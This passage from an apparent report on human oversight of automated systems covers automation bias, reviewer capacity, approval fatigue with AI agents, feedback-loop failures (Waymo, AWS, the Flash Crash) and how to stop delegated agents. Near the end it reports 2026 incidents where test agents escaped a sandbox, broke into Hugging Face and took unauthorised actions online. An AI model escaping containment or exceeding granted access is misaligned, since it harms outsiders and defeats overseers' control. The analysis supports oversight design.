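Later research mostly supports her. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* summarises Onnasch and colleagues' meta-analysis of earlier studies. As machines took over more of the work, people's workload fell and routine performance improved, but people understood the situation less well and coped worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes laboratory work in which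 people removed from control reacted more slowly and less accurately.

People can still do better with automation than by hand. In the simulated missions of *Teammates Instead of Tools*, participants correctly identified fewer targets when they worked manually than when software acted with their consent or subject to their veto. Automation helps every day, but its drawbacks appear only on rare bad days, so an operator who looks only at ordinary days will underestimate them.

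Studies of partly automated cars have measured how long drivers take to resume control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, cites an analysis of 520 takeovers in which the average across studies was 2.72 seconds. Individual studies' averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 30 metres per second, a motorway speed, a car travels about 82 metres in 2.72 seconds and nearly 600 metres in 19.79 seconds. The review also describes 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

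People who take over from an automated system still need time to regain control after they react. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* tested 30 people in a driving simulator and found an average reaction time of 3.12 seconds. Neither visibility nor the distance to the car ahead significantly changed reaction time, but the distance did affect how long drivers then took to bring the car under control. A designer who applies the time condition using reaction times alone will therefore allow too little time.

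### Trusting a wrong answer

A person with plenty of time may still accept bad advice. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

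The last column below is an illustration. It applies the experiment's results to a system that is right 85% of the time.

| Reader's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Overall, with a system that is right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 70.7% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 72.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 76.8% |

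Each group would be less accurate than the system's own 85%, so asking these readers to approve its ratings would do harm. The readers lost the most accuracy when the system was wrong. The experiment used a simulated product with a high error rate, so the figures do not apply directly to a hospital. They still show why the asking rule must use people's accuracy at reviewing a machine's answers rather than their accuracy when working alone.

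Doctors sometimes defer to AI systems that are wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians who used a language model showed automation bias even when the model was wrong. According to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, incorrect AI prompts in radiology and pathology have led doctors to reverse diagnoses they had got right.

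People can also trust a system too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or related biases in ten of them. It also found that some clinicians dismissed alerts, and that some clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw an error, even though the system was performing as expected. Bainbridge mentions an older study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

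### How many requests people can answer

Even perfect reviewers can handle only so much work. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 agents, each agent asks for help twice an hour, and a reviewer needs three minutes for each request. The number of reviewers needed is

**1,000 × 2 × 3 / 60 = 100.**

These 100 reviewers would have to work without a break. With 125, each would be busy for 48 minutes of every hour, which is more realistic but still demanding.

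If the agents ask independently of one another, the total varies little. An average of 2,000 requests an hour would rarely rise above about 2,130, and 125 reviewers can answer 2,500. But requests with a common cause arrive together. Suppose a change at one supplier confuses all the agents, and each asks six times in the next hour instead of twice:

| | 100 reviewers | 125 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
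| Requests that arrive in the bad hour | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Requests answered | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Backlog at the end of the hour | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| Wait for a request made at the end of the hour | 2 hours | 84 minutes |
| Time to clear the backlog once requests return to normal | Never | 7 hours |

The calculation assumes that reviewers answer requests in order without slowing down. The operator would need 300 reviewers to avoid a backlog, and most of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. With fewer, a backlog would lower every agent's chance of getting an answer in time, which the asking rule treats as fixed. This is likely to happen when the agents are facing something unfamiliar.

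### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went out across much of the city. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, did not control the substation or the lights.

Waymo's vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they may also request a "confirmation check" before crossing. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) explains that remote "fleet response" staff answer the vehicles' questions. On the day of the San Francisco outage, the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog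 formed. Waymo acknowledges that the delays contributed to congestion. It eventually suspended the service and told its vehicles to pull over.

San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) gives a harsher account in its summary of a public hearing on 2 March 2026. More than 1,500 of the company's vehicles stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. At least three vehicles got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

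Waymo told the hearing that the surge had also slowed its answers on the telephone line for emergency crews, so the people who could have told the company which vehicles to move first were waiting too. The company declined to disclose its ratio of remote staff to vehicles, or when it would have the capacity to respond faster. Without the ratio, outsiders cannot work out how large a surge the company could handle. For example, if 1,500 vehicles each sent one request at the same moment, and each answer took 30 seconds, 50 staff would need 15 minutes to answer them all.

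Stopping to ask for help is a sensible fallback for one car, but it becomes dangerous when hundreds do it at once, because they block the streets and each other. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular vehicles first. Remote help that treats each vehicle separately may not be able to free them in the right order.

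Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was small, and that they worked in smaller outages. It is now giving vehicles information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. The company in effect judges the outage once instead of judging thousands of intersections separately. This addresses the cause of the surge in requests and would scale better than hiring more staff. But it also removes a check, and Waymo's account does not include figures on how often staff responded to a request by telling a vehicle not to cross.

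### How people approve AI agents

Users of software agents face the same kind of demand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and computer files, and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do. For instance, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but the script may contain any command.

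Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users.

Anthropic reads this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which is plausible. The same data are weaker evidence that watching catches dangerous actions. People interrupted most often (32% of cases) to supply missing technical information or a correction, and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much. They also interrupt after the agent has started, so interrupting works best when they can undo the result. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions,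 only 0.8% looked irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. Anthropic's own model did the classifying, and the data cover a single provider.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each worked on a programming task and approved or refused an AI agent's commands. The researchers replaced one of the prompts with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A separate AI classifier that reviews each action blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

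The testers added little as a second check. They caught six of the 116 commands that the checker missed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 if their catches had been unrelated to the checker's, so they seem to have missed the same difficult cases as the checker.

Anthropic published these results to support making the checker its default. The testers were not working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose. Willison (2026), an independent software commentator, accepts that constant requests for confirmation cause fatigue but wants more independent verification of the company's safety claims. He also notes that the checker let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

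Two independent experiments found people more alert, though not reliably so. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve or reject every action let through 40% of these. Some of those approvals may have been reasonable, since a user may welcome travel insurance they never requested. That explanation is less plausible for the 35% who let the assistant read private messages.

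*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies actions that look harmless by themselves. In the paper's example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so nothing in the final request shows the problem. Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions, half of them about forbidden actions. With an ordinary prompt, they approved 55% of the forbidden ones.

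### Whether ordinary supervision is enough

Some people think these results matter little because companies already know how to supervise workers they cannot watch constantly. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* makes this case. An employer gives staff access only to what they need, reviews important work before using it, and introduces changes gradually. The essay argues that some of these methods should work better for agents than for people, because a company can create a new copy for each task, confine it to an isolated computer, and delete it if the result is poor.

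Others argue that competition will weaken these checks. The essay quotes a 2024 paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other AI researchers, who warned that organisations might have to cut back on expensive human verification or lose to rivals that did. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a person in the loop.

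The two sides agree more than they seem to, since few people on either side defend approving every action. The essay's author found step-by-step approval ineffective with his own programming agent. He often did not understand the commands and soon gave blanket permission for many of them. The two sides disagree about whether people can review larger pieces of work well enough and fast enough.

People evidently read plans more critically than requests to run a command, which gives some reason for hope. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to run a command. However, many users probably reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they have spotted a danger. None of the three experiments on approval tested whether people find hidden faults in finished work.

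The comparison with staff is also weak because copies of one model can all make the same mistake at once, which employees rarely do. Ordinary supervision therefore seems adequate for an agent that writes code on an isolated computer, where the work can wait for a reviewer, but much less so for a fleet of agents that book travel or drive cars, whose actions take effect immediately.

### What might help

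Reviewing a random sample of a tenth of the 2,000 hourly requests takes ten reviewers instead of 100, or 20 if they spend six minutes on each request instead of three. The other 1,800 requests go ahead unchecked, so sampling can reveal a pattern of mistakes but cannot prevent most individual ones. It therefore suits refundable bookings, where mistakes can be reversed, better than ambulance calls, where they may not be.

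The operator can also check how well its reviewers perform by occasionally inserting a dangerous request that the software will never carry out, as Anthropic did with its testers. If the travel firm's employees approved half of these requests, the firm would know to rely on spending limits instead. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often to keep people alert, because people would stop trusting it. Test requests should therefore be rare, and the firm should tell employees about each one soon afterwards.

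**Practice drills.** Bainbridge recommended that operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift or, if that is impractical, practise on a simulator. A simple simulator can teach how a plant generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce an unknown fault, so drills should teach general strategies as well as particular responses. She concluded that operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice from normal work.

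Drills for staff who supervise a fleet have to include a surge of requests. Staff who practise one request at a time will not learn which of 1,000 simultaneous requests to answer first, or when to stop answering and suspend the service. Waymo told the San Francisco hearing that it had since given its emergency telephone staff more training and set up a way to prioritise urgent problems.

Showing people fewer, better-chosen prompts does not seem to be enough to make them supervise well. In another part of Yan's experiment, an AI model cut the prompts from 18 to ten, and the ten included all seven actions that went too far. People still approved 46% of those seven. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private data. They chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they approved 67% of the excessive actions they saw. This group's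 blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people asked about every action, although Yan recruited some of its members later, without random assignment.

Better information helped more. Hossain and colleagues compared four kinds of prompt:

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
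| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The benefit of arranging them is uncertain. The estimated difference between the last two rows is 7.9 percentage points, but it could be as large as 19.7, or the plain log could be better by 3.8. The arrangement did not help with forbidden actions that depended on a chain of several steps, since people approved 7 of 30 with either version. The volunteers also saw a forbidden action half the time, and they would probably be less careful if they saw one only once in a thousand times.

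Good prompts take longer to read. At the median times in the table, 2,000 requests an hour would need about nine reviewers with the shortest prompt and 18 with the best one. An operator can use the better prompts only by asking for approval less often. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that prompts make clear what an action will do and whether it can be reversed. It also warns designers that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Software that stops asking after 50 approvals in a row may be relying on approvals that the reviewer gave without reading the prompts.

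**Time to decide.** People decided faster and, on average, more accurately with Hossain and colleagues' best prompt than with the plain log, so extra time does not guarantee a better decision. But people need some time to understand an unfamiliar situation. Bainbridge advised shutting a process down automatically where that is cheap and simple. Where it isn't, and the failure is slow enough, a few thoroughly practised actions may stabilise the process while the operator works out what has happened.

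Designers can give supervisors more time to respond by giving the system a safe way to wait, as when the travel agent holds a seat. A driverless car can wait for an answer at the kerb, but if it stops in the middle of an intersection it may block an ambulance.

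## How several adaptive systems interact and how they are stopped

When a self-driving car stops to wait for help, the vehicles around it have to adjust, and some of them may be self-driving too. Software systems affect one another in the same way. When the home-care company's feedback loop moves its calls to another alarm service, that service becomes busier, and its other customers' loops may then move their calls too. Each company can stop its own loop, but perhaps nobody has the authority to stop them all.

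### Ways to arrange several loops

*On Patterns for Decentralized Control in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, Schmerl and colleagues, 2012) describes several ways that engineers connect feedback loops. These arrangements differ in which of the four steps (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) the loops carry out together. When the loops have independent owners, the important difference is how much each owner has to give up.

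With *one central planner*, local programs collect measurements and carry out changes, but a single program does all the analysis and planning. For example, a central controller in a data centre can move work from one server to another. Central planning makes it easier to find the best plan for the whole system, but every owner has to hand over its data and obey the plan. A company can require this of its own departments, but three competing alarm services would probably refuse. The planner can also become a bottleneck, and nothing can replace it if it fails.

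In a *hierarchy*, each part keeps its own complete loop, and a higher loop sets targets for the loops below. The higher loop has to work more slowly than the lower ones, or it may change a target before they have finished responding to the previous one. A hierarchy suits parts whose owners accept targets but not detailed commands. For example, a grid operator's contracts may let it set requirements for a power plant and leave the plant's own controls to meet them. Hierarchies work less well when the targets conflict, and Weyns and colleagues warn that many layers can become very complex.

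Owners who accept no common authority can *negotiate*. Each plans for its own part and consults the others only about changes that affect them. Two cloud companies could agree to take each other's excess work without revealing why they have too much. Negotiation takes time and depends on each owner keeping its promises.

Owners can also *share information but decide locally*. Weyns and colleagues describe a network of traffic cameras that regularly contact their neighbours. If one camera stops answering, each neighbour removes it from its list and adjusts on its own. Decisions are quick, and owners only have to supply honest, prompt reports. But local decisions may conflict, and in the worst case the loops keep adapting to one another indefinitely.

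The default is *no coordination*, where each loop measures only the effects of the others, such as slower replies. The owners don't have to do anything, and most small customers of a cloud company or model provider have this arrangement.

A seminar report edited by Gerasimou, Vogel and Diaconescu (2019) lists three features that affect how a group of interacting adaptive systems learns: whether each system serves its own interests or the group's, how many are free of outside control, and how much each can observe of the others. Competing companies' systems usually serve their own interests, are free of outside control, and can observe only each other's outward behaviour. The seminar concluded that such systems need learning methods that settle quickly. An operator that cannot get any authority over the other systems should at least ask their operators to share information, since that burdens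 them least.

### How loops that work correctly can fail together

Suppose two home-care companies use the same two alarm services. Each company makes 60 calls a minute, and each service can handle 100. Both companies' loops follow a sensible rule: if the current service is overloaded, use the other one in the next minute. If both companies start with service A, they never settle:

| Minute | Calls to A | Calls to B | What both loops do next |
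|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 0 | Switch to B |
| 2 | 0 | 120 | Switch to A |
| 3 | 120 | 0 | Switch to B |

There is enough capacity for everyone, and both loops follow their rule, but one service is always overloaded while the other is idle.

Switching at random can break the cycle. If each loop switches only half the time when its service is overloaded, there is a 50% chance each minute that exactly one of them moves. The chance that they are still on the same service after five minutes is about 3% (0.5⁵). One company can do this without the other's agreement, because even if the other always switches, the chance that they separate is still 50% a minute. But random switching cannot help if the companies make more calls than the two services can handle.

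Loops can also keep a failure going after its cause has disappeared. Suppose an alarm service gets 80 calls a minute, can answer 100, and answers them in order. Callers who get no answer within 30 seconds give up and try again, up to twice. The service does not detect this, so it still processes the abandoned requests.

A fault now stops the service for one minute. When it restarts, about 120 requests are waiting, including 40 repeats. The service needs 72 seconds to clear them, so anyone who calls now will give up before getting an answer. Each caller makes three attempts, so 240 requests arrive each minute. The queue grows by 140 a minute, and every answer comes too late to be useful.

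Without the repeated calls, the service would have restarted with 80 requests waiting and cleared them in four minutes. Retrying makes sense for one caller, as it did in the Tele Assistance System, but here it prevents recovery. Someone has to limit new requests or discard the old ones.

### Amazon's cloud outage

Both kinds of failure occurred at Amazon on 19 and 20 October 2025. Customers of its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had trouble with many services in northern Virginia for more than 14 hours. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the trouble began in the system that automatically manages internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database on which many other Amazon services depend.

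A program called the Planner regularly wrote a plan that listed which machines should receive the database's traffic. Another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. Amazon ran three independent copies of the Enactor in separate locations so that the work could continue if one copy failed. Shortly before midnight, two of the copies interfered with each other:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force and began to apply it, but unusual delays held it up.
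2. The Planner meanwhile wrote many newer plans. Another Enactor quickly applied one of these and started to delete much older ones.
3. The delayed Enactor reached the database's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its earlier check was now out of date.
4. The other Enactor deleted that old plan, although it was now in use. This removed every machine from the address and left the system in a state in which no Enactor could apply another plan.

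Amazon ran three copies of the Enactor, which protected it against losing one but not against a conflict between two running copies. Checking immediately before each replacement, instead of only once at the start, might have prevented this conflict.

The problem began at 11:48 pm Pacific time. Engineers identified it 50 minutes later and had restored the addresses by 2:25 am. Other automatic processes then prolonged the disruption.

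One of these managed the physical servers on which customers rent virtual ones. It held a temporary *lease* on each server and renewed it through a check every few minutes. The checks needed DynamoDB, so they failed and the leases began to expire. Virtual servers already running continued to work, but Amazon could not start new ones on a physical server without a lease.

When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew the leases across its whole fleet. The attempts took so long that they expired before they finished, and each failure added more work to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for recovering from this. At 4:14 am they limited incoming work and began restarting some of the machines that ran the program, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 am every server had a lease again.

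New virtual servers could now start, but a backlog delayed their network settings. Another automatic process tests the machines that handle customers' traffic and removes any that appear faulty. It removed working machines because their settings had not arrived. These machines passed the next test, returned to service, and sometimes failed again. The repeated changes overloaded and slowed the testing system, and the delays triggered another automatic response that took more machines out of service.

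| Time on 20 October | What people did |
|---|---|
| By 2:25 am | Restored the database's addresses |
| 4:14 am | Limited new work and began restarting the lease machines |
| 9:36 am | Switched off the automatic removal of groups of machines that failed their tests |
| 11:23 am | Began to relax the limits on new work |
| 2:09 pm | Switched automatic removal back on |

The original address fault lasted 2 hours and 37 minutes, and the aftermath lasted almost 12 hours more. AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could correct them. It also said it would limit how much capacity the automatic tests could remove, and would restrict incoming work based on queue length. Limits like these seem especially useful because they reduce the damage from interactions nobody predicted.

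Amazon owned all of these loops, so its engineers, but not its customers, could switch off any of them. Customers had to wait unless they kept copies of their databases in other regions. They could use those copies, although recent changes took a long time to reach them.

### The Flash Crash

Trading programs belong to many owners, and each program responds to prices that the others help to set. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell and recovered so quickly that the event became known as the Flash Crash. Staff of two American regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, wrote the official report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). In *The Flash Crash* (2010), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the report at length and analyse trading records.

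At 2:32 pm, in an already unsettled market, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 *E-mini* contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In a normal market, this rule stops a large seller from selling too much when few people are trading.

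Volume is an unreliable sign of demand, however, because traders can pass the same contracts back and forth. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If other traders then resell contracts to one another until the volume reaches 20,000, the program sells 1,800, even though no new investor wants to buy. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) describes this loop, in which the selling raised the volume and the higher volume made the program sell faster.

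The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, and the price of the E-mini fell 5.1%. According to the official report, which Mother Jones (2010) quotes, investors with a lasting reason to buy or sell sold more than 80,000 contracts but bought only about 50,000. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, did not cause the crash but made it worse by rushing to trade ahead of others. By 2:45:28, offers to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day.

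At that moment, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. According to IFM (2011), traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not execute any trades. Selling pressure eased, and more buyers appeared. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the E-mini rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

The pause did not switch off the fund company's program, which kept selling into a rising market until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The exchange could pause trading between the programs without controlling the fund company's program, because E-mini trades had to go through the exchange. The pause gave people and software time to adjust their orders. A system whose parts all interact through one point can use this method even when each part has a different owner.

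A single event cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery, since buyers might have returned at those low prices anyway. But the timing suggests that it did, and the regulators' slides (CFTC and SEC, 2010) also date the start of the recovery to the pause.

### Side effects of market halts

Trading in individual shares remained disrupted after the E-mini recovered. *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, by the financial industry association SIFMA, explains that some firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had their own automatic pauses. The pauses protected these firms from trading on prices they did not understand, but also left fewer buyers for individual shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. Many of these trades came from ordinary customers' orders.

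A pause can also make matters worse if only some exchanges have one. A New York Stock Exchange rule slowed trading in a share when its price moved sharply, but other exchanges trading the same share did not slow down. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports regulators' early hypothesis that this difference worsened the disruption. One exchange can halt E-mini trading effectively because the contract has one main market, but when trading can move elsewhere, exchanges need to coordinate their halts.

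An official committee that reviewed the crash thought the five-second pause had worked well but warned that five seconds could be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. That is long enough for traders to cancel a mistaken order but not to work out what a bank failure means. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more use of short pauses, followed by an auction to restart trading in an orderly way.

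People may also change their behaviour because they expect a halt. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and closed the market for the day after a fall of 7%. The market closed early on two of the first four days, and the regulator then suspended the rule. One likely explanation is that investors hurried to sell before a halt could prevent them, which brought the halt closer. The evidence is not conclusive, because other factors were also pushing Chinese shares down.

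Halts suit systems in which a delayed action is still useful, such as markets, where a trade can usually wait five seconds. The relays in the Iberian blackout had no similar way to create a pause, because a power grid cannot suspend its customers' demand while voltages settle.

### Stopping work that has spread

To *halt* a system is to prevent it from acting any further. A *safe state* is one in which the system can remain without causing harm. Halting a system may leave it in an unsafe state. For example, if the firm halts the travel agent after it has bought a non-refundable flight but before it has booked the hotel, the customer has a flight but nowhere to stay.

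Before engineers replace part of a running system, they can bring that part to a *quiescent* state, in which it is not in the middle of any work that others depend on. Weyns and colleagues mention methods that do this. Stopping a system poses a similar problem, so an operator should have both an orderly stop, which finishes or reverses work in progress, and an immediate halt for cases where continuing would do more harm than leaving the work unfinished.

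Agents can also pass work to other agents. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article about defence systems, gives the example of an operator who suspends a system's authority to redirect military shipments. The main screen confirms the order, but another agent that received part of the work keeps redirecting shipments through a separate service. The article argues that when operators withdraw authority, the withdrawal must reach every such process and every queued job, and that operators should confirm this from records the AI cannot alter.

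For the travel firm, an orderly stop might have five steps:

1. Give the agent no new tasks.
2. Withdraw its permission to pay.
3. Cancel queued jobs, and ask every company that has received work from the agent to stop.
4. Have employees complete or cancel half-finished trips.
5. Compare the agent's record with those of the bank and the suppliers.

The firm can do most of this by itself, but it cannot shut down another company's software. It can only withdraw any permissions it has granted and ask that company to stop. To do either, it has to know who received the work, so the agent should not be able to delegate a task without recording it somewhere the firm can check. Work that other companies have completed, such as a confirmed hotel booking, may need to be cancelled separately.

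### Authority that expires

A stop order sent to another company may not arrive, or the company may ignore it. Permissions that expire unless someone renews them provide some protection, because the operator only has to refuse the next renewal.

Suppose the travel agent's permissions last 15 minutes and it takes four actions a minute. If the firm renewed the permission just before it decided to refuse, the agent can still take up to

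**15 × 4 = 60 actions.**

If the decision is equally likely to come at any point in the 15 minutes, the average is 30. One-minute permissions would reduce the maximum to four.

Delegation can extend this period. Suppose the travel agent can issue a fresh 15-minute permission to a hotel agent, which can issue another to an agent that books airport transfers. In the worst case, each issues a permission just before its own expires:

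| Agent | Latest time it can receive a permission | Latest time it can act |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 0 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Hotel | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Airport transfer | 30 minutes | 45 minutes |

The firm's refusal may therefore take 45 minutes to have its full effect. If all three agents keep working for as long as they can, at four actions a minute each, they can take 360 actions (60 + 120 + 180).

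The firm can avoid this with a rule that no permission may outlast the one it came from. A permission that the travel agent issued ten minutes into its own 15-minute permission would then last only five minutes. All three agents would have to stop within 15 minutes of the refusal, after at most 180 actions. The rule works only if the software that accepts the permissions checks the original expiry time.

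Shorter permissions also require more renewals and make agents more dependent on the renewal service. If the firm had 900 agents, 15-minute permissions would require an average of 60 renewals a minute, and one-minute permissions would require 900. A two-minute failure of the renewal service would stop every agent with a one-minute permission, and all 900 would then request renewal at the same time.

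Amazon's outage shows how expiry can spread a failure. The expired leases did not affect servers that were already running, which was a sensible way to fail. But expired credentials led another automatic process to try to replace the machines behind some customers' databases. Amazon could not start new machines at the time, so the process got stuck. Some of those databases remained unavailable until 4:05 am on 21 October, more than 25 hours after engineers had repaired the original fault.

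Operators should therefore decide in advance what a system does when its authority expires, and spread out the renewals after an outage. A travel agent whose authority has expired can stop taking new bookings. The home-care company's alarm system should lose its authority to change suppliers but keep its authority to call an ambulance.

### How long it took to stop AI agents in 2026

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 provide unusually detailed evidence of how long it takes to stop such systems. Both began during tests of how well AI agents find weaknesses in computer security.

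OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's agents got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In the other incident, which involved the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, including action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. It reports in its technical paper, which Willison quotes, that the attempts failed and that it knows of no harm outside the test.

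| | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| First reported unauthorised activity | 12 May, within OpenAI's own systems | 25 July |
| Main activity against outsiders | 10–13 July, at Hugging Face | 25–28 July |
| Alert that led to the stop | 19 July | 28 July |
| Response | Began stopping the tests the same day | Contained within about an hour of discovery |

OpenAI's alert came about nine days after the break-in at Hugging Face began and 68 days after the first activity inside OpenAI. AISI took about three days to detect its incident. The comparison is not exact, because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, while OpenAI's agents gained access that the company had not intended. AISI also gives a time for containment, whereas OpenAI gives only the date it began to stop the tests.

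In AISI's case, detecting the problem took far longer than stopping the agents. If they were active for about 72 hours before detection and one hour after, a response twice as fast would have shortened the incident by less than 1%. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that general monitoring of network traffic revealed the problem, and that a person outside the institute had rejected code that one of the agents submitted.

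OpenAI had earlier chances to act. One of its teams noticed some of the activity in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related system failure on 5 July did not understand its significance. Engineers rebuilt the affected system and withdrew the agents' credentials. Agents regained internet access on 8 July, the day OpenAI lists the rebuilding as complete. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The July response did not fix the underlying problem, and the tests resumed without anyone confirming that the agents could no longer reach outside systems.

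Because the systems had different owners, it also took longer to recognise what had happened. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alert, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked for credentials to be revoked and was told they already had been. Hugging Face had evidence of the damage and OpenAI had records of the agents' behaviour, so each might have understood the incident sooner with the other's information.

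Most of the dates for OpenAI's detection and response come from the company itself. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July.

Agents can take many actions before anyone detects them. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions over four and a half days. That is about 2.7 a minute, somewhat slower than the travel agent in the example. At that average rate, even if Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion an hour after the first action, about 160 actions would already have taken place.

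Expiring permissions would not have solved this problem by themselves. They limit only the authority an operator grants, and OpenAI's agents were using access that nobody had granted them. If a program had renewed the agents' permissions automatically, the tests would also have continued until someone noticed. Eurasia Review's article recommends that renewal depend on current evidence. The travel firm could renew its agent's permission only if the latest bank and supplier records match the bookings the agent has reported. If the records are missing, the agent should lose its permission to buy, though it could still search for fares while an employee investigates.

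## Who must keep control when several parties share a system

The travel firm can compare its agent's bookings with the bank's and suppliers' records only if those companies share them. If they refuse, the firm is still accountable to its customers. In systems with several owners, the party with a duty to oversee the system often needs access that only a party without that duty has.

### One agent and four companies

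Suppose the travel firm buys a second AI agent to screen job applicants. The agent reads CVs, ranks the candidates and drafts rejection emails. The company that built it rents the underlying model from a supplier, and the agent checks candidates' qualifications with an outside verification service.

| Company | Can inspect | Can limit | Is likely to notice | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | The model's weights and training | What the model will answer | General faults in the model | The builder's access to the model |
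| Agent builder | The agent's software, instructions and logs | The agent's tools and permissions | Errors that several customers report | The agent, for one customer or for all |
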